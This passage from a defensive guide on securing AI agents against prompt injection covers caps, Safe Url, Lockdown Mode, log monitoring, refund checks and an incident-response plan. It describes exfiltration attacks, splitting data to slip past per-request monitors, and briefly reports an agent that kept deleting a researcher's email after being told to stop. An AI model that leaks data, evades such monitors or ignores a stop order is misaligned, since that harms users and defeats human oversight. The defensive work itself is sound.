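A cap limits the damage from a hijack that nobody has noticed yet. *SoK* recommends limits on both short bursts and longer periods. An agent that reaches a limit should lose some of its autonomy, need a person's approval, or stop. If the assistant can send at most 20 outside messages an hour and the company takes three hours to react, a hijack can produce at most 60 messages. Payments need a cap on each payment and another on the day's total, because an attacker can split a large sum into small ones. Caps do little against data theft, because a single email can carry the price list.

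The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, which led the six-agency guidance, also wants people to be able to reverse an agent's actions after a task. The assistant could move unwanted mail to a folder that only an administrator can empty, and the software could keep earlier versions of its notes. Nobody can take back an email once a stranger has read it, so the mail server could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes to give the employee or an automatic check time to cancel one.

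### Safe Url

The EchoLeak attack sent stolen data out inside a web address. OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party this way.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check to keep an agent from leaking a user's data through the web addresses it loads. A crawler records addresses on the public web without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can load it. If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to find another way or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

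OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it too weak, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them. Checking the whole address avoids the redirect problem and reduces the number of warnings. This check would probably have caught the image address in EchoLeak, which passed because only its domain was checked.

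Safe Url doesn't stop the injection, so a page the agent opens can still mislead it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the underlying flaw to OpenAI in 2023, calls the defence a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible. The defence also works only where developers apply it, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. A company that copied the idea for its office assistant would protect the answer window, but the assistant could still email the price list as an attachment.

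### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks most routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations with unusually high security needs, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Agent mode and deep research are off. ChatGPT can't download files or fetch images from the web, and users can't let code written in its Canvas editor access the network. Software enforces these limits, so an attacker can't lift them by persuading the model.

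OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the feature's limits. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that makes the answer wrong. Memory keeps working, so a poisoned note could survive. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

The largest gap is in connected apps. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, the administrator decides which apps stay on. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app write anything an attacker might see. An administrator who leaves a mail app able to send therefore reopens the route the mode was meant to close.

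### Logs and failed calls

David C advises that, before launch, the team should know what normal use looks like and what an attacker might want, and then record enough to tell the two apart. David C suggests that this may mean recording the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other services. After an attack on the office assistant, the input is the most useful of these records because it contains the email that caused the attack.

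An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, so David C recommends detecting and responding to failed calls. Suppose the assistant tries three times in a week to write to an address the mail server blocks, each time after reading an email from the same sender. These attempts have done no harm, but the fourth email may succeed. Failed calls also have innocent causes, such as an agent trying another route after a refusal, so the team should group them by the text that came before them. The team won't get this warning if the attacker has practised on a private copy of the assistant.

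Checking the agent's replies is a poor substitute for monitoring its network traffic. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack in which an agent's automatic link preview led it to send data out. The attack worked about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's visible reply missed 95% of the successes. Monitoring network traffic was much better at detecting the attack and raised no false alarms in the control runs. Splitting the data across several requests made the attack less reliable but could get it past a check that examined each request alone. Monitoring should therefore track the total data sent to each destination.

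A successful hijack may leave no failed tool calls, so the team also has to look for successful calls that are unusual for the employee using the assistant, such as a first message to a new domain with a file attached. When an alert is strong enough, software can switch the assistant to read-only until someone has reviewed the alert.

The assistant must not be able to change its own logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and *SoK* recommends keeping logs on another machine in a form that reveals tampering. The logs will contain private mail, so the company should also restrict who can read them, remove passwords and keys, and delete old entries.

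### Customers who attack the application

A shop's support agent faces a different problem because the attacker is often the customer. OpenAI's examples are a customer who falsely claims that a refund never arrived and one who threatens harm unless the agent pays.

The safest design lets the model propose a refund and leaves the decision to the shop's server. The server checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account, that the customer paid for it, and that nobody has already refunded it. It takes the refund amount from the order record. It should also take prices from the product database, whatever discount the model has promised. If a customer persuades the model to offer a car for a dollar, the checkout still charges the full price, though the customer may use a screenshot of the offer to argue that the shop must honour it.

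These checks don't catch a customer who lies about a real order, for example by saying that a parcel arrived broken. The shop can reduce this risk by capping the refunds each account can receive in a month without human review. It can also limit how many messages an account can send, since repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely. Both limits should also apply to each payment card and delivery address, because a customer can open several accounts.

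Suspending an account is the last resort, and a single alarm from a filter doesn't justify it. Most such alarms are false, and a customer may quote a strange message to ask what it means. A sensible sequence would be to switch the account to human support, have someone read the conversations, and suspend the account if they show repeated attempts to get around the rules. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the espionage campaign it reported in 2025. An operator who loses one account can still come back with another, but the checks on the server apply to that one too.

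### After a suspected hijack

A company should rehearse its response to an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for prompt injection and for attacks on an agent's memory. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises confirming the type of incident and its severity before containing it. For an assistant that can send email, pausing it first makes more sense, because a needless pause does little harm.

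Suppose a client asks why the employee has sent him another company's price list. The response could go in this order:

1. Stop the assistant with a switch outside the model. Yan recounts how an agent went on deleting a safety researcher's email after she told it to stop. Block its network connections, hold its unsent mail and cancel its scheduled inbox checks. Save copies of its logs, notes and working files before anyone changes them.

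2. Revoke its credentials for mail, files and every connected tool, along with any password or key that appeared in its context. Then check that the old ones no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong token, and an intruder used the surviving one eight days later.

3. Inspect its memory and stored files. Restarting the assistant won't clear a poisoned note. Look also for altered drafts, calendar entries and summaries that other programs use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists cleaning up poisoned memory as a problem for further research, so the safer course is to restore the notes from before the first suspicious message and lose the later ones.

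4. Trace the source text. Start from the harmful tool call in the log and work back through everything that was in the context when the model wrote it. The source may be an email, a tool's description or a note from weeks earlier, in which case the restored notes may have to be older too. Search other employees' mailboxes for the same text, but keep it away from other agents. When Anthropic staff shared the prompt from their phishing exercise on Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

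5. Notify the people affected. They include the employee, everyone who received a message from the hijacked assistant, and anyone whose data it exposed. Tell the supplier as well, because someone may have broken into its mail account. A lawyer should check whether the company has to inform a regulator.

6. Add the case to the tests. Recreate the attack on the test copy of the assistant, with several rewordings, and fix whatever let it through. Bring the assistant back with read-only access first, and return its ability to send mail once the new tests pass.
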